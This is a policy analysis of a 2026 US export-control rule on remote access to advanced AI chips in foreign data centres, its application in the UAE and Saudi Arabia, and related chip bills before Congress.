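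The threshold is low compared with the systems that train leading AI models. The 25,000 A100s that OpenAI used for GPT-4 several years earlier had an aggregate TPP of about 125 million, ten times the threshold. The threshold is also less than half the computing power of the 1,700 H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in most countries order each year without a licence. The 249 GB300 racks that Megaspeed's subsidiary ordered had about 90 times the threshold's computing power.

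BIS justified the rule by saying that Chinese companies could use rented computing power to train and run models for cyber-espionage, disinformation, and the development of weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. A low threshold makes more sense for running models than for training them, because running them takes fewer chips.

Because the threshold is fixed, it will also become stricter as chips improve. It is equivalent to 760 Nvidia H100s or 200 GB300s. If a later chip had twice the GB300's performance, the threshold would be equivalent to only 100 of them unless BIS raised it.

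#### Adding data centres together

BIS adds "linked" data centres together to prevent a company from staying below the threshold by spreading one customer's work across several buildings. Morrison Foerster described linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

If a cloud company rents 500 H100s to Chinese customers in Johor and another 500 in Jakarta, each site has an aggregate TPP of 7.9 million, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the company needs a licence. Large cloud providers usually link their data centres for ordinary reasons, such as keeping a service running when one site fails. Morrison Foerster suggested that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

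The threshold applies to the computing power that Chinese customers can use, not to all the computing power in the building. The rule is less clear about how to count several small customers. Its introduction refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to computing power for "companies". Ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would be far below the threshold individually but above it combined, so a cautious provider would add up their computing power.

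Adding linked sites together also does not stop a Chinese company from renting 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers. The company would struggle to train one large model across them, but it could run copies of a finished model on all five. A provider that stays within the limit has no obvious way to know about the other four.

### The exception for recommender systems

Data centres don't need the new licence for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media app plays next. BIS reasoned that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses of advanced AI.

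This exception allows much ordinary business to continue. China's large internet companies run shops and apps with users around the world, and these need computers near the users. Without the exception, foreign data centres would also have lost some of their biggest customers.

The exception is harder to police than the rest of the rule because the chips used for shopping recommendations can also train a chatbot. Alibaba, for instance, runs online shops and develops AI models. A provider relying on the exception has to know what its customer is doing with the chips, not just who the customer is, but cloud companies generally promise not to look at customers' data. The provider could ask for a written assurance or monitor patterns of use, since a long training run keeps thousands of chips busy and recommendations usually don't. If the customer later switched the chips to training, the provider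 would need a licence.

### Ninety days for existing services

Some data centres were already providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies when the rule appeared. To continue, they must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November. Applying by then is not enough, so they depend on BIS to process a new type of application quickly.

A provider that doesn't want to wait can reduce its Chinese business below the threshold or end it. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". This threatens its supply of new chips but doesn't clearly make the continued rental illegal. BIS has a stronger claim to control an American supplier's next shipment than to control a contract between a Malaysian company and a Chinese one. The threat could still be enough to make providers comply, since a cloud company that can't buy new chips will soon have only old ones to rent out.

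Some shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have 30 days to arrive under the old terms. Morrison Foerster pointed out that this relief is conditional and separate from the 90 days for existing services.

### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS believes these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Before the rule, most buyers there, including Megaspeed, could order the chips without a licence.

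This requirement depends on the chips' destination, so it covers chips for a hospital or university as well as those for a data centre with Chinese customers. It has no 760-chip minimum.

The rule excludes buyers headquartered in the United States or with an American parent. Stan (2026) wrote in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that, in return, the American companies send the government monthly reports, but according to Morrison Foerster, the duty to report falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips.

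The exclusion gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage. Microsoft can fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The security argument for the exclusion is that US officials can investigate an American company more easily than a foreign one, but it also sends business to American companies.

The rest of the rule still applies to American owners. If Microsoft's Malaysian data centre provided more than the threshold to a Chinese company, the remote-access requirement in section 744.24 would apply.

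#### Adding or punishing countries

The Commerce Secretary may add any country to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Buyers in an unlisted country therefore can't be sure that their country will stay off the list.

BIS also warned that if governments tolerated evasion, it might restrict imports from their countries, impose new licence requirements on chips or downgrade their status in the US export control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion could lose access to American technology altogether. A threat to restrict imports is unusual in a chip rule, because it could hurt exporters unconnected to chips, such as those selling furniture or palm oil. The threat gives the five governments a reason to inspect their own data centres, which BIS could not do alone.

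The rule restores the older chip licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and Saudi Arabia remains subject to them.

### Chips that other companies design

A Chinese company that can neither buy nor rent advanced chips could design its own and have them made abroad, so the rule also changes the checks on foundries, which manufacture chips designed by other companies, and on the packaging firms that turn the silicon into usable products.

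The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* set up these checks in January 2025. If a designer had no approved or authorised status, the foundry had to presume that the designer's advanced processor was a controlled data-centre chip, and it needed a licence to ship the chip unless it could show otherwise. One way was to show that the chip had no high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, and that its number of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculations, was below a limit. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, the limit was 35 billion transistors for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029; an H100 has 80 billion.

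The new rule removes some of these ways of avoiding a licence for designers in countries that face a chip licence requirement. Morrison Foerster explained that the location of the designer's ultimate parent can also count. A chip designer in Singapore may now find it harder to have an ordinary processor made in Taiwan, because the foundry has fewer ways to prove that the processor has nothing to do with AI.

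### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally removed the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement and several of the exceptions that went with it.

It also removed an export control on model weights, the numbers set during an AI model's training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had introduced this control for certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. A company with a copy of the weights can run the model without repeating the training, so the weights can be more valuable than the chips. The US government now has a stricter rule for renting out AI chips but no specific export control on model weights.

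Morrison Foerster noted that BIS kept the older framework's exception for companies that need chips for manufacturing, and that BIS's authority over foreign-made chips produced with American technology still applies worldwide. That authority is very important to the new restrictions, because without it BIS would struggle to control a shipment of Nvidia's chips from Taiwan to Malaysia.

### Who wrote the rule

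The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the National Security Council, which advises the president, and the Treasury Department with directing the work and writing the text. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

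The press release didn't explain why the White House had drafted the rule instead of BIS. The White House may have wanted control of a measure that affected relations with China shortly before Trump's planned summit with Xi Jinping. It may also have lost confidence in the Commerce Department, which was under attack for its handling of Megaspeed. Neither reason would explain why BIS went out of its way to announce who had drafted the rule. The press release reads as though officials there wanted people to know that the rule was not their work.

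BIS has to process the applications and enforce the rule, and the published text directs general and technical questions to its staff. If the press release is accurate, this also creates a practical problem, because companies will be asking BIS staff to interpret provisions that other departments wrote.

### How far the scandal caused it

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal, although work on it was already well advanced. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, which had appeared by 12 November, cited two people familiar with the process. Wiley also called the rule "long-awaited".

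The November rule followed earlier measures on remote access. In January 2026 BIS wrote a condition into its rule for selling some advanced chips to China. According to the text in the Federal Register, recipients had to screen their own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. On 12 January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS explicit authority over remote access.

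The rule came out ten days after the New York Times report of 6 November. Even a motivated government does not usually write 132 pages on processing thresholds, foundries and licence exceptions in that time, so the scandal is a better explanation for the rule's timing than for most of its contents. The Information suggested that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics, which would have given officials a good reason to hurry.

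They may also have added to it late. Morrison Foerster wrote that lawyers had generally expected some of the changes but not others. Megaspeed had a business or a project in four of the five newly listed countries, all except Brazil. The list could be a last-minute response to the news, but US officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and could have drawn it up much earlier.

The urgency is clearer from the procedure Commerce used. It issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it, and Johnson noted that agencies often reserve this form for emergencies. Commerce relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual consultation.

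### What lawyers dispute

#### Were earlier rentals legal?

The rule makes a series of assertions about the legal status of earlier AI data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. Morrison Foerster described these assertions as "significant but contestable". If those projects already needed licences, their owners could face penalties for business they believed was lawful, so this may be the most expensive disagreement for them.

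The owners have a good argument that large rentals to Chinese companies did not generally require a licence before the rule. BIS had twice concluded that providing cloud computing was not subject to its regulations, and it never withdrew that opinion in general terms. Its warning of May 2025 covered only customers training models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. If every large rental to a Chinese company had already required a licence, there would have been little need for a new requirement or a 90-day period to comply with it.

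The government's argument is stronger for contracts in which the customer pays the full price of the servers in advance and is their only user, as Alibaba's subsidiary appears to have agreed with Megaspeed. The government already required a licence to supply chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. Holland & Knight's summary of that requirement refers to chips "destined to" such companies, but the introduction to the new rule describes it as covering chips exported "for" them. "For" could include machines that a data centre buys on a Chinese customer's behalf, even if the customer never owns them. The wording may be accidental, but an investigator could use it against a contract like Megaspeed's.

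A provider that rented spare capacity to a Chinese company by the hour looks much safer. The chips were there anyway, so it is hard to see how anyone exported them for that customer.

#### Does BIS have the authority?

A data-centre owner could argue that BIS, in issuing the rule, gave itself a power that Congress was still debating. The Remote Access Security Act would expand the bureau's power to regulate foreigners' use of controlled technology through the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* attributed the House vote on the bill partly to a perceived gap in the bureau's existing powers. The Senate had not passed the bill by 6 December 2026.

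BIS has a reasonable answer for new chips. It has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use them, and a supplier that knows a chip will serve a Chinese AI company is in a similar position to one that knows a machine tool will make missile parts. BIS can restrict exports on this basis without regulating the cloud itself.

The claim is weaker for a chip that a foreign company bought legally years ago. In that case, BIS treats renting the chip to a new customer as a transfer of the chip, which comes close to regulating the rental itself. Wiley describes the old position as narrowed, not abolished, so a provider could still contest the point. Congress could settle it by passing the bill.

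#### What could still change

BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, although it does not have to change the rule in response. Morrison Foerster identified the threshold and the method of adding linked data centres together as key issues for companies to raise. Cloud providers would gain the most from a narrower definition of "linked", since the current one could cover much of an ordinary international network.

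The deadline for existing services falls only 29 days after the comment period ends, so providers have little time to see whether their comments succeed. Those with Chinese customers will have to apply for a licence under the rule as it stands or begin moving those customers out.

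## What the US rules leave open in the Gulf

The November rule extended chip licensing to five more countries. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were already covered, though the UAE had exemptions for some buyers. The separate requirement on remote access applies in both states because it depends on who the customer is, regardless of where the data centre is.

### The licences each state still needs

The November rule changes the legal basis of licensing for Saudi Arabia more than the practice. It restores the licence requirement for Country Group D:4, which includes Saudi Arabia. BIS had never stopped enforcing that requirement, so Humain still needs a licence, as it did before November. BIS explained in the Federal Register in July 2026 that its regulations still contained the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, but that it enforced this only for certain country groups and for Chinese-owned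 buyers.

The rule's exclusion for American companies covers only the five new countries, so Amazon and xAI can send chips to their own data centres in Malaysia without a licence but still need one to send them to Riyadh.

The November rule almost certainly leaves the July easing for the UAE in place. In July, BIS moved the country from group D:4 to A:5, a status that no other Arab state had received, as Ata noted in *Major US boost for UAE*. The older requirement for D:4 countries did not apply to A:5 members. BIS described its new country requirements as coming "in addition to the current license requirements". Neither its summary of the November rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions withdrawing the UAE's list of exempt recipients. G42 can therefore keep importing chips without a licence until 6 April 2027.

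The position of Emirati companies outside that list is less clear. In July, BIS wrote the UAE into the regulation itself for weaker controlled chips. For the most powerful ones, it relied on explanatory comments in the rule's introduction, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Those comments kept the worldwide license requirement in force for the UAE, but the November rule abolished it. BIS surely meant licensing to continue, since a list of exempt buyers would be pointless if everyone were exempt. Still, a supplier selling GB300s to an unlisted Emirati company would be safer checking the rewritten regulation than relying on the July comments.

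G42's exemption does not cover every licence requirement. BIS stated in July that a place on the list "does not overcome" the requirements in part 744 of its regulations, which concern particular uses and users. The new remote-access requirement is in that part, so G42, Microsoft and the other listed companies can import as many chips as they like but still need a licence to provide a Chinese customer with more computing power than the rule's threshold.

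### Dent's argument about the Gulf

Elizabeth Dent published her article for The Washington Institute on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and it also appeared in Foreign Policy magazine. She called the rule the most serious effort yet to close the loopholes through which Chinese companies get American chips and computing power, but she did not think it had dealt with the Gulf.

Dent sees why Washington wants these projects, which could keep American technology at the centre of what the Gulf states build. But the companies that will operate the chips keep extensive ties with China and will rent some of the chips to others. China could therefore gain access through a contractor, a cloud customer, or hardware and software connected to American systems, without any chip leaving the building and possibly without the Gulf partner knowing. Dent called the region a litmus test of whether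 Washington can enforce its new approach in other countries.

She recommends independent checks on G42 and safeguards to stop China from exploiting the company's access to sensitive technology. She also expects evidence from Saudi Arabia that officials can protect data centres and cloud services from unauthorised access.

Dent's description of extensive Chinese ties fits Saudi Arabia better than G42, which has publicly given up its Chinese suppliers. Investigators have not publicly documented Chinese access through a data centre in Saudi Arabia or the UAE. Her argument is about the risk of such access, and its strength depends on how much of that risk the existing rules cover.

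### A tenant with a Chinese parent

Suppose an Abu Dhabi company on BIS's exempt list owns 5,000 GB300s, and a software company in Dubai asks to rent some. The software company is registered in the UAE and employs local staff, but its parent is in Shenzhen, so it counts as a Chinese customer under the November rule.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), and each GB300 has about 60,000. Whether a licence is needed depends on the arrangement.

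| What the tenant does | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rents 150 GB300s, as the operator's only Chinese-owned customer | No | 9 million TPP, below the threshold |
| Expands to 300 | Yes, before the expansion | 18 million TPP |
| Rents 300 only to recommend products in an online shop | No | Exception for commercial recommender systems |
| Rents 300 through an Emirati reseller | Yes | The rule covers indirect access |
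| Buys its own GB300s and puts them in the operator's building | Yes, from the first chip | Sales to Chinese-owned companies need a licence anywhere |

BIS confirmed in May 2026 that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence to receive advanced chips even if it is in the UAE, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The Dubai company could rent almost 200 GB300s without the licence it would have needed to buy one.

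The tenant is not on BIS's exempt list, but this probably doesn't affect the operator's exemption. The exemption requires every end user to be on the list. US export rules define an end user as someone who both receives and uses the item, and a tenant receives only the results of its calculations. If tenants counted as end users, G42 could not use exempt chips to serve an ordinary Emirati start-up either.

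#### What the operator has to know

The operator has to find out about the parent in Shenzhen, which is easy if the parent appears in the company register and much harder if it sits behind several holding companies. An operator that searches properly and still misses the parent does not break the rule, but once it learns of the parent, it can't safely keep providing 300 chips without a licence.

The tenant could also affect the operator's next order. BIS said the requirement covers chips destined for data centres that will provide a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies. Read literally, that includes chips for the data centre's other customers. If Nvidia knew about the 300 rented chips, it might need a licence to send the same site another 10,000, even though the buyer was on the exempt list.

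G42 would risk the supply for a very large project to earn rent on about four racks, so it has good reason to refuse such a tenant or keep it below the threshold.

In Riyadh, the remote-access threshold would be the same, but the operator would already have needed a licence to import the chips. Its conditions might restrict Chinese tenants well before they reached 200 GB300s. The US government has not published the conditions for Humain, so outsiders can't tell whether they do.

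### Where the rules stop

#### Cloud customers

The new rule has the most effect on the cloud customers in Dent's argument, but it doesn't cover small rentals, and a customer can do a lot of computing with one that lasts long enough. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model in late 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. A customer with 750 H100s, just under the threshold, could do that much work in a little over five months. V3 is far behind the best models of late 2026, but it was a serious model two years earlier.

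The rule also depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese minority investor does not by itself make a customer count as Chinese. An Emirati company with an Emirati parent and a large Chinese shareholder could rent thousands of chips without triggering the requirement, then share what it learned with that shareholder.

Licence conditions could close both gaps, for example by requiring the operator to report every customer with Chinese investors. That would help with Humain's licensed chips, but the July list of exempt recipients imposes no such duty on G42.

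#### Contractors

The November rule does little about contractors because it measures the computing power supplied to companies. A technician who repairs the cooling system or administers the servers may have extensive access to the machines without renting any.

A contractor would struggle to use hundreds of chips for months without anyone noticing, but stealing a model would be easier. Someone with an administrator's password could copy the model's weights and run them on chips elsewhere. The November rule removed the specific export control on weights, though a thief would probably have ignored it.

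The main protection is the physical security and cybersecurity that BIS has required in earlier Gulf licences. Companies that import chips under the July exemption have to rely more on their own precautions. OpenAI has a commercial reason to protect its models at Stargate UAE, whatever BIS requires. A smaller company renting machines from Core42 or Humain has to trust that provider's security.

#### Connected hardware and software

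A data centre also contains network switches, power controllers, cameras and management software, any of which could come from China. The November rule controls American chips and the servers that hold them but not the other equipment on the same network, so an operator could install a Chinese cooling controller without asking BIS.

A compromised controller could let an intruder shut down a data hall or look for a way into more important systems, but it would not by itself give a Chinese company much computing power. The risk is therefore mainly espionage and sabotage, which cybersecurity conditions would address better than a limit on rentals. Cisco is supplying the networking for Stargate UAE, which reduces the danger there. Saudi Arabia still works with Chinese technology companies, which makes the risk at its data centres harder to assess.

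In its July rule, BIS gave the listed American companies easier access to security equipment for data centres, such as thermal imaging cameras, but it did not give G42 the same access. G42 may need a licence for the cameras that guard its data centres, although it can import 10,000 AI chips without one.

#### Owners and partners

Dent's concern about G42's ownership and partnerships falls largely outside the November rule. G42's headquarters are in Abu Dhabi and its controlling owner is Emirati, so its own use of the chips does not count as Chinese use, even if it works with a Chinese partner. BIS has more freedom to consider such relationships when it decides whether a company belongs on the exempt list, a decision it may have to make about G42 by April.

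### How good are the replies?

Dent's argument doesn't require G42 to be dishonest. The company's defenders can point to its break with Chinese suppliers and to its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment. G42 also has a strong incentive to behave well, since it could lose both the exemption and its future chips after one serious breach. But its good faith doesn't help much if a tenant lies about its parent company or a contractor steals a password.

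Having American operators is a better reply, at least for Stargate UAE. OpenAI and Oracle will run the cluster, and US authorities can demand their records and prosecute their staff much more easily than those of a foreign company. This does not apply to Core42's own cloud or Humain's. And if the smuggling charges against Super Micro's co-founder, which he denies, are true, American ownership does not guarantee compliance.

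The US and UAE governments also vouch for the arrangement. In July, BIS called the UAE a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods, but acknowledged in the same passage that smugglers might try to exploit the country's new status and transport links. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States had received in return for relaxing the controls. Even if the UAE's trade controls are excellent, they are designed mainly to stop goods at borders, and a Chinese company that rents computing power in Abu Dhabi sends nothing through customs.

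A more general objection is that if Washington refuses to sell chips, the Gulf states will buy from China. This fits official policy, since the Bureau of Industry and Security presented the November rule alongside a commitment to promote "the global adoption of American technology". Dent has some sympathy with the objection, since she and Grant Rumley made a similar point in 2024.

The objection is reasonable against a ban, although Huawei has few chips to spare for now. It is much weaker against inspections. Humain is unlikely to abandon Nvidia and accept slower chips, new software and a long wait to avoid visits from export control officers. The company might well resist if American officials demanded a say over Saudi Arabia's other partnerships with Chinese companies.

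### What inspectors could find out

Inspectors could fairly easily check whether the chips were still there. An order of 35,000 GB300s fills about 486 racks, so a small team could check every rack's serial number within days. They could also check electricity use, because a busy data centre missing 50 racks would draw almost 7 MW less than expected.

To do this, the inspectors need a reliable list of what arrived. For licensed chips, BIS can start from the quantity it approved. It has no such figure for chips that G42 imports under the exemption. American export filings cover goods leaving the United States, so they miss any rack shipped directly from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi. BIS would have to ask Nvidia, the server maker or G42 for their records, which should exist because exporters still have to keep them. The law firm Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*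 (2026) advised companies to continue full checks on end users and end uses.

Establishing who is using the chips is harder. Inspectors would need customer contracts, payment records and logs of how many chips each customer used. They would then need to trace the customers' owners, possibly through several countries. A list of people with administrator accounts would help them assess the contractors, and an inventory would reveal any Chinese network equipment. Finding a hidden weakness in that equipment takes specialists and much more time.

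A single inspection may accomplish little. Megaspeed's subsidiary recorded its order for 249 GB300 racks a month after US agents inspected the company. Customers and contractors change, so inspectors need regular access to the records, and BIS has to act on what they find.

#### Does BIS have the staff?

BIS did not say in the July rule how many export control officers it keeps in the UAE, how many data centres they have visited or whether they also cover Saudi Arabia. The Gulf has only a few very large AI sites, so even a small team could probably count the chips. That will become harder if the UAE splits up its campus.

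BIS probably can't closely monitor every tenant without more people or outside help. This requires staff who understand both cloud computing and export law. Under the November rule, the bureau must also handle licences for five more countries and judge remote-access applications from around the world, some of them before 17 February. It must then address G42's status by 6 April.

Independent auditors could do much of the routine checking, with BIS officers examining a sample of their work. BIS can write such audits into the conditions of Humain's next licence. Its best opportunity with G42 is the April deadline, when it could require regular audits and access to customer records in return for a longer exemption. The exemptions for the eight American companies on the list have no expiry date, so BIS would have to reopen them to add the same requirements.

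## The chip bills before the US Congress

Members of Congress had been trying to tighten controls on chip exports for well over a year before the Nvidia scandal. The scandal gave three of their bills a much better chance of becoming law. All three target China. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, the Chip Security Act would let officials verify where a chip is, and the MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. Only the Chip Security Act would add a requirement to an ordinary sale to G42 or Humain.

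### The AI Overwatch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) had seven Republican sponsors, led by Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren.

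The Senate bill sorts data-centre chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). "Covered" chips start at 4,800 and "restricted" chips at 21,000. An H200, at about 15,800, is covered but not restricted. BIS could license it for a Chinese buyer, but only after giving Congress 30 days' notice, with a copy of the application and a certification that the buyer does not support China's military or intelligence services. A GB300, at about 60,000, is restricted, so BIS would have to refuse a licence. It would also have to refuse a licence for any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which would stop Nvidia from selling China new chips designed to fall just under the higher limit.

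The bill would cancel existing licences for Chinese buyers too. BIS would then have to reject every new application until two weeks after the government sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

These restrictions apply to buyers that are in a "country of concern" or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there. The bill names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Secretary of State could add others, but only from Country Group D:5 as it stood on 1 January 2026. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in D:4, so adding either would require a new law.

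| Sale | Rules in December 2026 | Senate bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| GB300s for G42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | No change |
| GB300s for Humain | Licence from BIS | No change, and no notice to Congress |
| GB300s that Amazon owns and runs in Riyadh | Licence from BIS | No licence, if Amazon qualifies as a "trusted United States person" |
| H200s for a Chinese-owned company in Dubai | Licence from BIS | Refusal at first, later a licence after notice to Congress |
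| GB300s for the same company | Licence from BIS | Refusal |

#### An exemption for American companies in the Gulf

The provision in the third row of the table could matter most to the Gulf. It would let a trusted American company send chips to any country outside D:5 without the usual licence, provided the company kept ownership and control of them. The company would also have to meet security standards, check its customers and either undergo annual audits or attest to its compliance. Amazon and xAI could then supply their Saudi sites as freely as American companies now supply Abu Dhabi, which would remove one of Riyadh's main disadvantages. The exemption covers two sections of the export regulations but not the new one on remote access, so renting a large number of the chips to a Chinese customer would still require a licence.

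Humain could not use the exemption for its own chips. G42 would probably struggle to qualify even if it became a US company by April, because a trusted company may not install most of its computing power outside the United States, and G42's main cluster is in Abu Dhabi. The bill requires BIS to consider extending the exemption to allied countries, but it defines these as the members of Country Group A on 1 January 2026. This excludes the UAE, which joined the group six months later.

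Congress may also have dropped the exemption. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reproduces Banks's list of the main provisions in the version he got into the Senate's defence bill in July, and the list does not include the exemption. That version limits the ban on the most advanced chips to 18 months. The House committee had wanted at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

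Gulf buyers might gain a little from the restrictions on China. Khawam estimated that China could buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips under the Trump administration's January 2026 rule. If Congress slowed or blocked those sales, Nvidia could use some of the manufacturing capacity for other customers, though Gulf buyers would have to compete with American companies for it.

### The Chip Security Act

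Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, the day Trump unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists Moolenaar among the other House sponsors and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, as the lead sponsor in the Senate. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records a committee vote of 42 to 0 for an amended version.

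The bill would require the Commerce Secretary to set standards for location verification. Advanced chips would need this verification before being exported, moved between foreign countries or transferred within a foreign country. According to PolicySoup's *Chip Security Act*, licence holders would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The verification requirement applies by chip type, apparently regardless of destination, so it would cover a GB300 bound for Abu Dhabi or Riyadh.

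Supporters favour ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Abu Dhabi within five milliseconds cannot be more than 750 km away. That rules out Shanghai, at about 6,500 km, but not southern Iran. A faster reply or additional servers would narrow the area.

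Regular location checks would fill a large gap for American officials in the UAE, where BIS has no approved quantity to check G42's racks against. They would show whether chips that Nvidia had shipped to G42 were still in the country, without inspectors having to visit. It is less clear who would have to report a missing chip, because a supplier using G42's exemption does not hold a licence.

Location checks would not detect remote access. If a Chinese company rented 5,000 chips in Riyadh through a front company, every chip would still report its correct location. The bill would also come too late for many of the chips meant for the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, because Commerce would have to write the standards before it could enforce them.

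Nvidia has objected publicly, saying it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. A foreign government might well hesitate to buy a computer that Washington could switch off. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The location check would reveal very little about a Gulf customer, since the sites of these data centres are already public. A badly designed check could still create a security weakness, so Nvidia's objection has some force against the eventual standards, though less against the bill.

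### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act has little bearing on Gulf buyers. It would push US allies to restrict further sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia makes such equipment. Japan and the Netherlands have the most at stake, since their companies and American ones dominate the industry.

Cutting off Huawei's manufacturers from foreign machines could affect the Gulf indirectly, because Huawei would find it harder to expand its limited production. The Gulf states would then have an even weaker alternative to American chips. In July, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

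### The route through the defence bill

Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than half a century, so members attach bills to it that might never pass alone. Senators moved to add all three chip bills in July 2026, four months before the scandal. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the NDAA and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's.

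The scandal made the chip provisions harder to remove. On 10 November, four days after the New York Times report, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called on Congress to pass the three bills, and Moolenaar said the defence bill should include restrictions on chip exports (AsiaOne, *US lawmakers push China chip rules after Nvidia CEO allegations*, 2026). Two days later Moolenaar described Huang as one of the strongest opponents of export controls and said the allegations cast "a whole new light" on that debate. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that a proposed package of changes to the Senate's defence bill included location verification and a ban on selling very powerful chips to countries of concern.

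Tim Scott, whose Banking Committee handles export controls in the Senate, first endorsed the bills on 3 December, the day Huang testified before the committee, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill and needed only Scott's approval.

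On 4 December the negotiators were expected to release the final text within days. Neither chamber had voted on it by 6 December. The agreement among leaders made the bills likely to pass, but negotiators have dropped chip provisions at this stage before. The GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority, had passed the Senate before the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it and negotiators dropped it in 2025.

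#### The White House and Nvidia

The White House viewed the two main bills differently. David Sacks, then its AI and crypto "czar", replied "Correct" to a social media post that described the AI Overwatch Act as an attack on presidential authority. The administration had issued no formal position on the Chip Security Act by June 2026, according to Legis1, a site that tracks legislation, but it had recommended location verification in July 2025.

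Banks says his bill writes Trump's own policy into law. This is fair for Blackwell chips, because the administration was not allowing their sale to China anyway. But the notice and certification requirements for the H200 would change Trump's policy, because he had approved those sales and would now have to defend each new licence to Congress.

Huang had publicly opposed the AI Overwatch Act before the scandal. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that the two companies were lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions. Nvidia and AMD were Humain's two main chip suppliers. Neither Nvidia nor the White House immediately commented on the bills when Reuters asked on 10 November.

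### What lawmakers want for the Gulf

At the sessions of 1 to 3 December, lawmakers discussed export policy mainly in connection with China. Scott's examples of remote access were all in South-East Asia. No lawmaker appears to have used the sessions to demand new limits on the UAE or Saudi Arabia, even though Nvidia had announced a major Middle East expansion, in Israel, the day before Huang's House interview, as Al-Monitor's *Nvidia CEO faces US congress as chipmaker expands in Middle East* (2026) pointed out.

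Warren has been the most outspoken critic of chip exports to the Gulf, but the Overwatch bill she co-sponsors would leave the UAE's July exemptions in place. This is probably because the bill needs support from both parties, and Republicans who will vote to stop Trump selling chips to China may not vote to undo his deals with Abu Dhabi.

### Can Congress stop a licence?

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that "Congress has limited direct power here" because export licences belong to the executive branch. He is right about the present system, in which BIS decides on Humain's applications and G42's exemption, and Congress has no vote on either.

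But Congress created that system and can change it. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the president controls chip exports largely under authority that Congress delegated in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Khawam pointed to a close precedent in the defence act for 1999, which moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the Commerce Department to the State Department in response to worries about technology reaching China. Congress could similarly end the UAE's exemptions or require congressional approval for large Gulf sales.

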